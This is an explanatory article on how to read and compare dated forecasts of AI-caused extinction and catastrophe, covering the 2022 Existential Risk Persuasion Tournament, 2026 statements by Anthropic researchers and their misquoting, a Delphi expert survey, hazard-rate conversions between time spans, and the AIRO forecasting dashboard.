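# AI Extinction Forecasts over Short and Long Time Spans: Comparing Probabilities of Different Sizes and Setting Priorities by Them

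## What a dated extinction forecast says

A dated extinction forecast gives the probability that humanity will die out by a stated deadline, either from one cause or from all causes together. For artificial intelligence, that probability depends heavily on the deadline. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people make predictions, asked superforecasters for their estimates. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-range questions. Their median forecast was a 0.0001% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2030 and a 0.38% chance by 2100, as Rose Hadshar and the institute later reported.

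The 0.0001% forecast for 2030 is one in a million, and the 0.38% forecast for 2100 is about one in 260. The 2100 figure is 3,800 times the 2030 figure. Forecasters usually describe gaps of this size in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, and this one is a little over three and a half orders of magnitude.

The same person can hold both beliefs because both are cumulative probabilities: each covers the whole stretch from the day of the forecast to the deadline. That stretch is the forecast's horizon, here about eight years in one case and 78 in the other. An extinction in 2027 would count towards both figures, and an extinction in 2080 only towards the figure for 2100. So the later figure can never be the smaller one, and how much larger it is depends on when the forecaster expects the danger to come. The superforecasters' median for 2050 was 0.03%. Subtract that from 0.38% and 0.35 percentage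 points remain, so more than nine tenths of the risk they saw in this century lay after 2050. (This is approximate, since the difference between two medians need not be the median of the differences.)

These forecasters placed the risk so late largely because they did not expect the relevant technology soon. The tournament also asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom, known for his work on superintelligent machines, would affirm the existence of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at nearly all cognitive work. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives the superforecasters' median probabilities as 1% by 2030, 20.5% by 2050 and about 74% by 2100.

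If we assume that AI can cause extinction only after AGI arrives, the 2030 figures imply a one in 10,000 chance of extinction given AGI by that date, and the 2100 figures imply about one in 200. The later arrival of AGI explains a factor of 74 in the original gap, which leaves a factor of about 50. Time could plausibly explain the rest. An AGI built in 2029 would have a year or two to destroy humanity before the 2030 deadline, whereas one built in 2050 would have half a century before the 2100 deadline. Hadshar's summary of the team discussions includes some arguments that fit this explanation, namely that the logistics of killing everyone would be extremely hard and that millions of people live in very remote places. This rough calculation mixes medians from different sets of people (about 30 superforecasters answered the AGI question, against 88 for extinction), so only its general direction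 can be trusted.

### Beliefs, medians and outcomes

Forecasts of AI extinction are subjective probabilities, because there are no past AI extinctions from which to calculate a frequency. Each number measures how strongly a person believes that extinction will occur. Someone who gives one in a million considers it about as likely as drawing the one marked ticket from a million. Two well-informed people can give different numbers without either making an arithmetic mistake.

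Asteroid risk differs from AI risk in that forecasters can count past impacts. For extinction from natural causes such as asteroids, experts and superforecasters gave nearly identical figures, around 0.004% by 2100. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, an economist and a research director at FRI, cited this as evidence that experts do not simply give higher numbers for everything.

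A median is the middle answer when all the answers are sorted by size. It is a sensible summary for this sort of data because a few very high answers would raise an average. But it doesn't show how high those answers are. If the most worried superforecaster had moved from 5% to 50%, the median would have stayed the same. "The median superforecaster" also may not be a single person, since different people may be in the middle for 2030 and for 2100.

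Interpreting a forecast requires attention to how it defines the outcome as well as to the probability. In the tournament, extinction meant that AI wiped out humanity or reduced the global population below 5,000. Catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humans within five years, or about 800 million people at the 2022 population. Existential catastrophe is broader than extinction. The philosopher Toby Ord, in his 2020 book *The Precipice*, defines it as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which people could survive. If AI systems took permanent control of the world but left everyone alive, that would be an existential catastrophe, but it would not meet the tournament's definition of catastrophe or extinction. A disaster that killed a fifth of humanity, followed by a full recovery, would count only as a catastrophe.

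Public debate about AI risk often leaves out both the outcome and the date being forecast. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists well-known estimates of the probability of "doom", from 10–20% for the deep learning pioneer Geoffrey Hinton to 99.9% for the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. It adds that many experts give no time frame and that "doom" can mean extinction, existential catastrophe or permanent disempowerment. Without a date, readers can't tell whether to compare Hinton's 10–20% with the superforecasters' figure for 2030, their figure for 2100, or neither.

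### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The 2022 figures come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which FRI ran from June to October that year. Karger and the psychologist Philip Tetlock, whose earlier research had identified the superforecasters, began planning it in 2021. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the existing estimates were scattered across Ord's personal table of risks, a quick conference survey and a few policy reports. Definitions of AI risk ranged from people finding the technology annoying to human extinction. The organisers spent roughly six months writing detailed definitions so that participants would all be forecasting the same event.

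The tournament had 169 participants, evidently 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar's summary reverses these two counts, but its tables show 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions. The experts worked on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats or climate change, in universities, industry and think tanks. Only about 30 of them specialized in AI.

About 500 people applied as experts, and research assistants judged who qualified. Karger calls the result a convenience sample, meaning that it consists of people willing to take part and does not represent experts in general. The sample could be biased in either direction. The most alarmed experts may have felt they had better things to do than forecast for four months, while three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks too small to be worth the effort. Readers commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing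 "Forecasting Existential Risks"* pointed out that about 42% of the experts had attended a meetup of the effective altruism movement, which takes a strong interest in existential risk, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. They also noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

Participants went through four stages. They first made forecasts alone. The organisers then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters, and experts in teams with experts from all fields, and asked them to discuss and revise their forecasts. Next they merged the teams, so that superforecasters and experts had to argue with each other, and asked for another revision. Finally, each team looked at other teams' forecasts and could update once more. According to Matt Clancy's *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), there were 59 questions,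 and participants typically spent dozens of hours on them. Everyone had to answer the questions about existential risk. Each participant also got a random selection of the remaining 45 or so, which covered shorter-run matters such as spending on the largest AI training run.

Paying people for accuracy is easy enough when the answer arrives in two years. FRI set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 and used a proper scoring rule, under which people can expect the best score by reporting what they really believe. Teammates also voted on whose comments and explanations had been most useful, and the winners got cash prizes. None of this helps with a question about 2100, because few people would change their answer today for a small payment due after their death, and if a forecast of extinction proved correct, nobody would be alive to be paid.

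Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, proposed a substitute called reciprocal scoring. The organiser asks skilled forecasters to predict the median answer of another skilled group, without seeing that group's answers, and scores them on how close they come. The feedback takes days instead of decades. If each group expects the other to think hard and answer honestly, the best strategy for both is to report the most defensible answer they can work out. There is some evidence that this works on questions with known answers. Karger described an experiment with 1,500 members of the public in three groups of 500. The group that had to predict superforecasters' answers did about as well as the group that FRI paid for accuracy, and both did better than the group with no incentive.

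In the XPT, participants gave three answers to each long-run question: their own belief, their guess at the superforecasters' answer and their guess at the experts' answer. According to Karger, only the two guesses were scored. The headline long-run figures are the participants' own beliefs, so no payment depended on them. Hadshar's summary, which is less exact, describes the long-run forecasts as incentivised.

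Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that the tournament's participants spent four months trying to persuade each other, but neither side's forecasts moved materially. Karger, who read the exchanges as they happened, thought some were excellent and others were closer to a quarrel between two ten-year-olds. The paper also found that the participants most concerned about AI gave unusually extreme forecasts over long horizons but not over short ones. It suggests this is because people look for evidence that confirms their views, and do so more freely when an embarrassing score is further off.

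### The AI forecasts by horizon

The table gives the median forecasts for AI when the tournament closed on 31 October 2022. "Experts" here means only the AI specialists.

| Outcome caused by AI | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe (more than 10% of humans die within five years) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| | AI experts (30) | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
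| Extinction (fewer than 5,000 survivors) | Superforecasters (88) | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| | AI experts (29) | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

The experts' probability of extinction by 2030 is 200 times the superforecasters', but their probability of extinction by 2100 is only eight times as large. In percentage points, the gap grows from about 0.02 to 2.6. Whether the two groups disagree more about the near or distant future therefore depends on the measure, and Karger advises choosing it by its use. The ratio suits someone who multiplies the probability by the size of the loss, because the product changes by the same factor, while percentage points suit someone who wants to keep a risk below a fixed ceiling, such as 1%.

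The ratio between the probabilities of catastrophe and extinction also changes with the time span. The superforecasters thought an AI catastrophe was 100 times as likely as extinction by 2030, but less than six times as likely by 2100. So they thought a catastrophe within eight years, if one happened, would almost certainly stop short of extinction, though it might still kill far more than a tenth of humanity. They were considerably less confident of this for a catastrophe by 2100.

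Reciprocal scores, which measure how well people predict others' answers, give a reason to lean towards the lower numbers, though not a strong one. The 16 superforecasters with the best scores had a median of 0.088% for extinction by 2100. The five AI experts with the best scores had a median of 0.24%, less than a tenth of the figure for AI experts as a whole, but five people is a tiny group. Hadshar also notes that the superforecasters scored higher because of how well they predicted one another, and they are a small community whose members have talked about forecasting for years. It is unknown whether skill at predicting others' answers carries over to accuracy about 2100.

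These figures are easy to misquote. The experts' 3% refers to extinction caused by AI. For extinction from any cause, the median was 6% among experts in all the fields and 1% among superforecasters. Karger himself quoted 3% and 0.38% for AI earlier in his interview with Rodriguez, but late in the interview he gave 6% and 1%. Among participants who answered a survey after the tournament, the median forecast for AI extinction by 2100 had been 0.225% for superforecasters and 2% for AI experts. These medians are lower than those in the table only because the sample includes fewer people.

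That survey also asked for a conditional forecast, the probability of extinction by 2100 if AGI arrives by 2070. The superforecasters said 1% and the AI experts said 6%. The question did not specify AI as the cause, so the rise from 0.225% to 1% is only a loose measure of how much the superforecasters thought AGI would affect the risk.

All of these numbers are estimates people made in 2022. The participants made their last updates a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and half of the period up to 2030 has since passed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compared early forecasts with outcomes and found that both groups had underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. A 2026 expert panel is a better source for current opinion. The XPT remains valuable because it asked two groups the same questions at the same time, with the same definitions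 and three different deadlines.

People who want to act on these forecasts first need to check that the questions match in event, cause and deadline, and convert forecasts with different horizons before comparing them. They can then estimate the risk over the next few years and over decades, and record it in a form that distinguishes one in a million from one in ten thousand. Next, they need to test the forecasters on questions that resolve soon enough to be informative. Setting priorities comes last, and the largest risk is not always obvious even then. The XPT's superforecasters thought nuclear war was more likely than AI to kill a tenth of humanity by 2100, but that AI was more likely to kill nearly everyone.

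## Matching the event, the cause and the deadline before comparing two numbers

Two forecasts can look as if they contradict each other when they only answer different questions. To find out, a reader can check four things about each:

- the event: what has to happen, including any threshold of deaths or money
- the cause: whether AI has to bring the event about directly or only contribute to it
- the deadline: the date by which it has to happen, counted from the day of the forecast
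- the condition: what the forecaster assumes about the world, such as rapid AI progress or no new regulation

If all four match, forecasters who give different numbers really do disagree. In 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people with opposing views on AI and asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The concerned group gave 20% and the sceptical group 0.12%. When one of the four differs, some of the gap comes from the difference between the questions, and sometimes nearly all of it does.

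### The deadline: "the next decade" and "the end of the decade"

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and posted a warning on X. Two days later the post had over 150 million views, according to Fortune (2026). Coxon wrote that the people building AI believe it "could kill us all by the end of the decade", which gives a deadline but no probability.

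Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment science, or research on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He replied that Coxon was correct and added, "I personally think it is >10% within the next decade." A third researcher at the company, Samuel Marks, wrote that developers believe AI could cause extinction "or similarly bad outcomes", and that this could happen in the next few years. Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) quotes all three posts. Only Hubinger gave a probability, and his deadline is September 2036. Marks described a broader event than the other two.

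Within days, commentators were repeating Hubinger's estimate with a deadline about six years too early. The journalist Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quoted him correctly but a few sentences later restated his figure as a greater than 10% chance that AI will destroy us by 2030. An Irish Times column published the same month, *If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030* (2026), also used the 2030 date, and its headline included the question of whether to bother with a pension.

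Hubinger was endorsing Coxon's post, so readers saw their claims together, and anyone who combined Coxon's date with Hubinger's number got a forecast that neither had made. Readers can also easily misread "the next decade" as "this decade". Axios opened its story with three researchers warning that AI could destroy humans "this decade", which matches Coxon's deadline but not Hubinger's.

Other outlets made the opposite mistake and gave Coxon the longer deadline. Leong (2026) did so in the headline *Anthropic Safety Researcher Quits, Warns AI Could Kill All Humans By 2036*, as did Novara Media in *Anthropic Researcher Warns AI ‘Could Kill Us All Within a Decade’*. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) got this right the day after the posts, reporting a probability of over 10% for human extinction within the next decade.

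The error matters because Hubinger's figure implies very little about the risk by 2030. The probability he gives to extinction by then can't be higher than the one he gives for 2036, but it could be almost as high or close to zero. According to the British radio station Gaydio, he also wrote that "the risk from present models is low" and that his worry was superintelligence, arising when AI builds smarter versions of itself. That suggests the early years carry less of the risk than the later ones, but he also thought this process was happening faster than expected. Any figure for 2030 requires an assumption about how the risk is spread over the ten years, and he didn't state one.

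Gaydio reports that Darren Jones, a former chief secretary to Keir Starmer, cited Hubinger's comments in a letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham that called for a multinational treaty on AI. A government might reasonably choose different measures if it expected the danger within four years rather than ten.

Even "by 2030" is ambiguous, since it can mean before the year begins or before it ends. A forecast made in September 2026 covers about 40 months on the first reading and a year more on the second.

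Shendruk's main complaint, however, was that such numbers are hunches without data behind them. As evidence she listed five well-known estimates, from above 0% for Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to above 95% for the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Her list, like other lists of "doom" estimates, gives no deadlines, but the 2022 tournament she also cites supports her point about disagreement. Everyone there answered the same question about 2100, and the answers in nearly every group still ranged from 0% to about 75%.

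### The event: a million deaths or a tenth of humanity

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, conducted in late 2025. The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts give anonymous ratings, read each other's reasons and revise their ratings. For 18 of 24 AI risks, the experts' average probability of "catastrophic outcomes" by September 2030 was at least 10%. The highest averages were 21.5% for AI systems with dangerous capabilities and 21% for AI-assisted weapons and cyberattacks.

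The following summer, another group of experts gave much lower probabilities for an AI catastrophe by 2030. Their median in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* was 0.08% if AI progress is slow and 1% if it is rapid. Depending on which figures you compare, the first group looks 10 to 270 times as worried as the second.

Most of this gap probably comes from different definitions of "catastrophe". The institute's question kept the threshold of its 2022 tournament, the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. In the Delphi study, experts divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. The full scale, published by MIT FutureTech, the research group that hosts the data, covers ten kinds of harm. More than a million deaths counted as catastrophic, but so did a financial loss of over $100 billion, a global loss of privacy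 or a worldwide collapse of democracy. If a risk could do several kinds of harm, experts were to use the highest level, so catastrophic harm of any one kind was enough.

The forecasting group Samotsvety (2024) counted four pandemics in the past hundred years that each killed more than a million people: COVID, HIV/AIDS, the Hong Kong flu and the influenza of 1957–58. That rate alone, 4% a year, gives a chance of 1 − 0.96¹⁰, or about a third, of another within ten years, whereas nothing in the same hundred years killed a tenth of humanity.

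The financial threshold is easier still to reach. Saeri and colleagues first set it at $10 billion, then raised it after a pilot because some AI risks already cost more than that every year. For comparison, the FBI recorded nearly $21 billion of losses from cyber-enabled crime in 2025. Five years at that rate would pass $100 billion without anyone dying. (Much of that crime may have nothing to do with AI, and it isn't clear whether the experts added up losses over five years or imagined a single disaster.)

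The institute's panel also provides a direct test, because the same people forecast a much smaller event, an AI-driven incident that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The median expert gave this a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens, a 25% chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying the two gives about 16%. (The institute's wording could also mean that the overall chance by 2031 is 25%.) The panel's forecast therefore rose from 1% at most to 16% or more, mainly because the threshold was lower, and 16% is well within the range of the Delphi results.

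The two smaller events differ, however. Fifty deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, and the Delphi study counted harms to privacy and democracy that the panel's question left out. Each Delphi figure also covers only one risk. The chance that at least one of the 24 leads to catastrophe can't be lower than the largest single figure, 21.5%, and could be much higher. If the 18 risks were independent and each stood at exactly 10%, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9¹⁸, or 85%. Saeri and colleagues caution against this kind of inference, since they never asked for the joint probability and the outcomes are likely to be correlated. Still, the Delphi figure comparable to the panel's 16% is probably above 21%, so the two groups may really disagree.

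Some of the remaining difference may come from who answered. The Delphi experts were specialists in AI risk, and some had nominated themselves. Each rated only the risks in their own fields, so between 34 and 163 people rated each risk. People who choose to study a danger may be more worried about it than their colleagues are, though they may also know more about it.

The choice of average may matter even more, because the Delphi study reports means and the institute reports medians. If nine experts say 1% and a tenth says 91%, the mean is 10% and the median is 1%. Saeri and colleagues found that their experts disagreed sharply on the probability of the catastrophic level, and the mean and median can differ widely when experts disagree that much.

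Some of the press coverage changed the event. Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe* (2026) reported in its first sentence that experts saw a 20% chance of AI acquiring dangerous abilities with weapons, or doing harm on a scale that "could kill millions". The University of Queensland (2026), where the study's corresponding author works, described the event more carefully as a million deaths, $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. These outcomes can't be separated, because the experts gave one probability for the whole level of harm, and it doesn't show how likely they thought a million deaths was.

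### The cause: AI as the killer or as a contributor

Suppose someone with little training in biology uses an AI model to design a virus, releases it, and a billion people die. AI contributed to those deaths, but the immediate cause was a person releasing a virus. One forecaster might count this as an AI catastrophe and another as a biological one, even if both think it equally likely.

The institute's panel gave separate forecasts for a catastrophe "directly caused by AI" and for one from any cause. Assuming rapid AI progress, the medians for 2100 were 10% and 15%, so a broader definition of cause could raise the AI figure only to 15%, even if AI contributed to every possible catastrophe. Assuming slow progress, the median expert attributed only about 30% of the total risk to AI, so counting every contribution could more than triple the figure. That is still a much smaller effect than the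 threshold had on the same panel's near-term forecasts.

Some of the panel's members argued that AI is becoming so involved in every route to catastrophe that it is hard to imagine one without it. Others thought the dangers that don't involve AI were substantial. They disagreed partly about the world and partly about what "caused by AI" means, and a single percentage can't separate the two.

Unclear causes also lead to double counting. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that an AI system that helps to make a bioweapon plausibly belongs under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks". If the developer released the system too early to beat a rival, the same deaths could also count under "competitive dynamics", which the experts put at 16.6%. The three figures add up to 59%, but that total may include the same disaster three times.

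### The condition: what the forecaster assumes

The panel's figure of 0.08% applies if AI progress is slow, and its figure of 1% applies if progress is rapid. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is a capable assistant to human workers, while in the rapid one it matches or surpasses the best humans at both cognitive and physical tasks. Quoting 1% as "the experts' forecast" treats rapid progress as certain. To get an overall probability, a reader has to weight each figure by how likely its scenario is. Someone who gives rapid progress a 25% chance and slow progress a 75% chance gets 0.25 × 1% + 0.75 × 0.08%, or about 0.3%.

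The Delphi finding about 18 risks also assumes "business as usual", meaning that organisations and governments add no further protections against AI risks. The experts gave a second set of answers assuming pragmatic, cost-effective measures. In those answers, the probability for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to 12%, and only five risks stayed above 10%. Saeri and colleagues described these measures only briefly, so different experts may have pictured quite different policies.

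Hubinger stated no condition. Presumably his figure already includes his own guesses about whether companies will slow down and whether governments will step in.

### Comparing Hubinger's forecast with the others

Forecasts that don't match can sometimes still be compared, if one outcome implies the other. If AI killed everyone by 2036, it would also have killed more than a tenth of humanity by 2050. If Hubinger is consistent, he must therefore put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 above 10% too. The panel's median for that event and date is 5%, even assuming rapid progress. His probability is at least twice the panel's median, and differences between the questions can't explain the gap.

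The same reasoning doesn't work for the Delphi study's 21.5%. Extinction is far worse than the study's threshold required, which would make Hubinger more worried, but his forecast also covers six more years, which could make him less worried. The table shows this check for his forecast and six others.

| Forecast | Event | Role of AI | Deadline | Condition | Compared with Hubinger's figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
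| Hubinger, 2026: over 10% | All humans die | Does the killing | September 2036 | None stated | – |
| Coxon, 2026: no figure | All humans die | Does the killing | End of the decade | None stated | No probability to compare |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament: 3% | Fewer than 5,000 people survive | Direct cause | 2100 | None | Hubinger is more worried: higher number, earlier deadline (but their forecasts are four years older) |
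| Expert panel, 2026: 5% | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Direct cause | 2050 | Rapid AI progress | Hubinger is more worried: higher number, worse event, earlier deadline |
| Expert panel, 2026: 1% | Over 10% of humanity dies within five years | Direct cause | 2030 | Rapid AI progress | Unclear: worse event, but later deadline |
| Expert panel, 2026: about 16% | 50 deaths or $100 billion of damage | Drives the event | 2031 | None | Unclear: much worse event, but later deadline |
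| Delphi study, 2025, dangerous capabilities: 21.5% | Over a million deaths, over $100 billion lost, or another harm at the top level | Direct cause or contributor | September 2030 | No new protections | Unclear: much worse event, but later deadline |

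## Converting a probability from one time span to another

The simplest way to get a figure for 2030 from Hubinger's forecast of over 10% by September 2036 is to assume that every year carries the same risk. There is an exact formula for that case. Real forecasts rarely follow it, and how a forecast departs from it shows when the forecaster expects the danger to come.

### The formula for a constant yearly risk

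The hazard rate is the probability that an event happens in a given year, provided it has not happened before. Call it h, and suppose it stays the same every year. Humanity gets through the first year with probability 1 − h. It gets through two years with probability (1 − h) × (1 − h), because it has to survive the first year and then the second, and through T years with probability (1 − h)^T. The probability P of extinction within T years is the remainder:

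P = 1 − (1 − h)^T

Usually the forecaster supplies P and T, and the reader wants the probability over some other span of t years. Rearranging the equation gives the chance of surviving a single year, which is (1 − P)^(1/T). Raise that to the power t for the chance of surviving t years, and subtract the result from one:

probability over t years = 1 − (1 − P)^(t/T)

Assuming a constant hazard rate, a 10% risk over ten years means the chance of surviving one year is 0.9^(1/10), or 0.9895, so the annual risk is about 1.05%. Early September 2026 to the end of 2030 is about 4.3 years, so the probability for that span is 1 − 0.9^(4.3/10), or about 4.4%. If "by 2030" means before that year begins, the span is 3.3 years and the probability is 3.4%. Hubinger said "more than" 10%, so both figures are minimums if the hazard rate is constant.

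By the same arithmetic, the commentators more than doubled the forecast when they moved the 10% to 2030. A 10% risk in 4.3 years implies a hazard rate of 2.4% a year, which gives a risk of about 22% over ten years.

Simple proportion would have worked nearly as well here, since 43% of 10% is 4.3%. It works as long as the probabilities are small. Adams (2017), in *Risk, Failure Probability, and Failure Rate*, considers land that floods on average once every 100 years. The chance of at least one flood in ten years is about 9.5%, slightly below the 10% from adding ten yearly risks of 1%. Over a century, adding the yearly risks gives 100%, which can't be right because some centuries pass without a flood; the formula gives 63%.

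### How much the answer depends on the assumption

Hubinger doesn't say or imply in his posts that the risk is the same every year. The table keeps his ten-year figure at exactly 10% and varies only how the yearly risk changes over time.

| How the yearly risk moves over the decade | Probability by the end of 2030 |
|---|---|
| Halves every year | 9.5% |
| Stays constant | 4.4% |
| Rises in a straight line from zero | 1.9% |
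| Doubles every year | 0.2% |

The highest answer is almost 50 times the lowest, although all four agree about 2036. His remark that present models carry little risk fits the last two rows better than the first two, but it doesn't help us choose between 1.9% and 0.2%.

Extending a short-term forecast over a longer span can produce even larger errors. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) describes what medicine might achieve with superintelligent help. He notes that healthy people in their early twenties in developed countries have a yearly death rate of roughly 0.07%, and that someone who kept that rate for life could expect to live about 1,400 more years. That figure would be far too high as a prediction for today's 20-year-olds, because death rates rise with age. People don't make this mistake about human lives because they know roughly how mortality changes with age,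 but there is no comparable record of how the risk from AI changes over time.

Lenders face the same problem when they know a borrower's chance of defaulting within 12 months and need the chance over the whole life of the loan. Open Risk Manual's *How to Estimate Lifetime PD from 12 month PD* warns that this conversion always requires extra assumptions. A common one is a constant hazard rate, which may not be realistic.

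### What happens when the formula meets real forecasts

Scaling the 2022 superforecasters' 0.38% for AI extinction by 2100 down to the end of 2030 gives 1 − 0.9962^(8.2/78.2), or about 0.04%. Their own figure for 2030 was 0.0001%, about 400 times lower. The AI experts' forecasts fit the formula better, but scaling their 3% for 2100 still gives 0.32% for 2030, 16 times their own figure of 0.02%.

Converting a short-span probability to a longer span produces an error of the same factor. Someone who knew only the superforecasters' 2030 figure and extrapolated it to 2100 would get 0.001%, and would wrongly conclude that the superforecasters saw almost no danger from AI this century.

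An analyst who has forecasts for several deadlines can do better by letting the rate change from one period to the next. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* took a similar approach to the tournament's forecasts about engineered pandemics. Its model has a quiet period followed by a "time of perils" with a constant yearly risk. In that second period, the superforecasters' answers imply a yearly extinction risk of about one in 625,000, and the domain experts' answers imply one in 4,375.

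Clancy wanted to judge whether faster science is worth its dangers, and the timing mattered little for that question. Starting the dangerous period immediately instead of in 15 years lowered the estimated return on science by only about 5%, even at the experts' rate. Timing would matter far more to someone deciding what to do before 2030, because it determines whether there is any danger to act on by then.

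### The AIRO forecasts, period by period

In September 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute launched the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO), a public dashboard on which AI models forecast catastrophes. It is a good example for working out how the yearly risk changes because it gives probabilities for the same event at several deadlines.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026), the Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO) uses the four eligible models, at most one from each model family, that score highest on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale. At launch these were OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.5 Pro and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Opus 5. Each model chooses its own web searches, reads what it finds and submits probabilities with a short rationale and its main sources (Forecasting Research Institute,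 *Automated AI Risk Outlook (AIRO)*, 2026). The whole process runs again every week. The forecasts have deadlines ranging from six months away to 2100.

The headline question is about a catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, with AI as the proximate cause. Other questions cover AI taking power from humans, and smaller harms from epidemics, cyberattacks and misaligned AI. Some of those smaller harms can qualify through economic damage alone, so forecasts of them are not forecasts of deaths.

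AIRO's published figure is the unweighted median of the four models' answers, which is the average of the middle two. For an AI catastrophe by 2050, the median is 6%, and the answers range from 1.5% (Opus 5) to 7.5% (GPT-6 Astra). Since the middle two average 6% and neither can exceed 7.5%, neither can be below 4.5%. Three of the models therefore roughly agree, with answers between 4.5% and 7.5%, and Opus 5's answer is much lower.

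On 10 September 2026, the median probabilities of an AI catastrophe were 0.01% within 12 months, 0.47% by the end of 2030, 6% by the end of 2050 and 12.3% by 2100. If no catastrophe has happened before a period starts, the chance of getting through it is the chance of reaching its end without one divided by the chance of reaching its start without one. The constant-hazard formula then converts that chance into an annual hazard rate for the period.

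The first period is a single year, so its hazard rate is 0.01%. The chance of reaching September 2027 without an AI catastrophe is 99.99%, and the chance of reaching the end of 2030 without one is 99.53%. Dividing the second by the first gives a 99.54% chance of avoiding a catastrophe between those dates, given that none has happened before. The risk over those 3.3 years is therefore 0.46%, or 0.14% a year. The table continues to 2100.

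| Period | Length in years | No catastrophe by the start | No catastrophe by the end | Risk during the period, if none before | Implied hazard rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2026 to September 2027 | 1 | 100% | 99.99% | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| September 2027 to end of 2030 | 3.3 | 99.99% | 99.53% | 0.46% | 0.14% |
| 2031 to 2050 | 20 | 99.53% | 94% | 5.6% | 0.29% |
| 2051 to 2100 | 50 | 94% | 87.7% | 6.7% | 0.14% |

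Slightly more than half of the century's risk falls after 2050 because that period has more years. The yearly risk is typically about twice as high before 2050 as after it. Someone who looks only at the cumulative figures, which keep rising, could miss this drop.

Each rate is also an average over its period, and the actual hazard may vary within that period. If the hazard grew by the same factor every year until the end of 2030, it would have to nearly triple each year to match the first two forecasts, and it would reach about 0.5% by the end of 2030. That is well above the average for the following two decades, so the hazard would peak around 2030 and fall soon afterwards. The four published numbers also fit a path on which the growth slows earlier and the hazard peaks in the 2040s.

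#### Medians and rounding

These rates are also approximate because they come from medians, and the difference between two medians may not match the risk that any one forecaster sees in the years between. If three forecasters give 1%, 4% and 5% for 2050 and, in the same order, 9%, 5% and 6% for 2100, the median rises by two percentage points, from 4% to 6%. The first forecaster's estimate rises by eight points, and the other two rise by one point each.

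Calculating the rates for each forecaster separately and then taking the median solves this problem. AIRO publishes each model's forecasts alongside the combined ones, which makes this possible. Rounding also matters, at least for the smallest number. A printed 0.01% could be anything from 0.005% to 0.015%, so the first year's hazard may be up to 50% lower or higher than calculated, but the later rates would barely change.

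### Why a yearly risk can rise and then fall

Much of this pattern is explained by a distinction in Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*. A state risk comes from being in a certain condition and accumulates while that condition lasts. A transition risk, which he called a step risk, comes from passing through a change. EA Forum's *State vs. step risk* gives asteroids as an example of a state risk. If nobody can deflect them, a large impact is more likely by 2030 than by 2029, just because there is one more year for it to happen. It calls AI perhaps the clearest example of a step risk.

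Bostrom's 2026 paper illustrates the two kinds of risk with the choices of a patient who has severe heart disease. Without an operation, the patient has a small risk of dying every day, and that risk accumulates. With one, the patient runs a much larger risk during the operation but, if all goes well, faces less danger afterwards. Only the untreated disease roughly fits the constant-hazard formula, and even there Bostrom has the daily risk slowly growing. Dividing the risk of the operation by the number of days in the year would not give the patient's actual risk on any day.

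The formula usually works for natural dangers. In *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?*, McAleese (2022) converts Ord's estimate that all natural risks together have about a one in 10,000 chance of causing an existential catastrophe per century to one in a million per year. By contrast, McAleese expects the cumulative risk from superintelligent AI to jump when someone builds it and then probably stop growing, because either the catastrophe would have happened or a well-aligned system could prevent later ones.

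If forecasters knew the year of such a transition, the hazard rate would be zero in every other year. Because they don't, they have to spread the risk over all the years in which the transition might happen. *Survivorship curves and existential risk* describes how uncertainty about the date turns a sharp drop in humanity's chance of survival into a more gradual decline of the same total size.

A small example shows how this can produce a rise and a fall. Suppose the transition carries a 12% risk of catastrophe whenever it comes, and the chance that it will have come is 4% by the end of 2030, 50% by 2050 and nearly 100% by 2100. Multiplying gives a risk of 0.48% by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 12% by 2100, almost exactly AIRO's figures. The yearly risk climbs as the likely dates approach and drops once they have passed, although the transition is equally dangerous whenever it comes. The 50% is plausible,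 since the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives 2050 as the experts' median date for AGI. But other combinations would fit equally well, so the match is no evidence that the four models reasoned this way.

#### Faster progress moves the risk forward, and also adds to it

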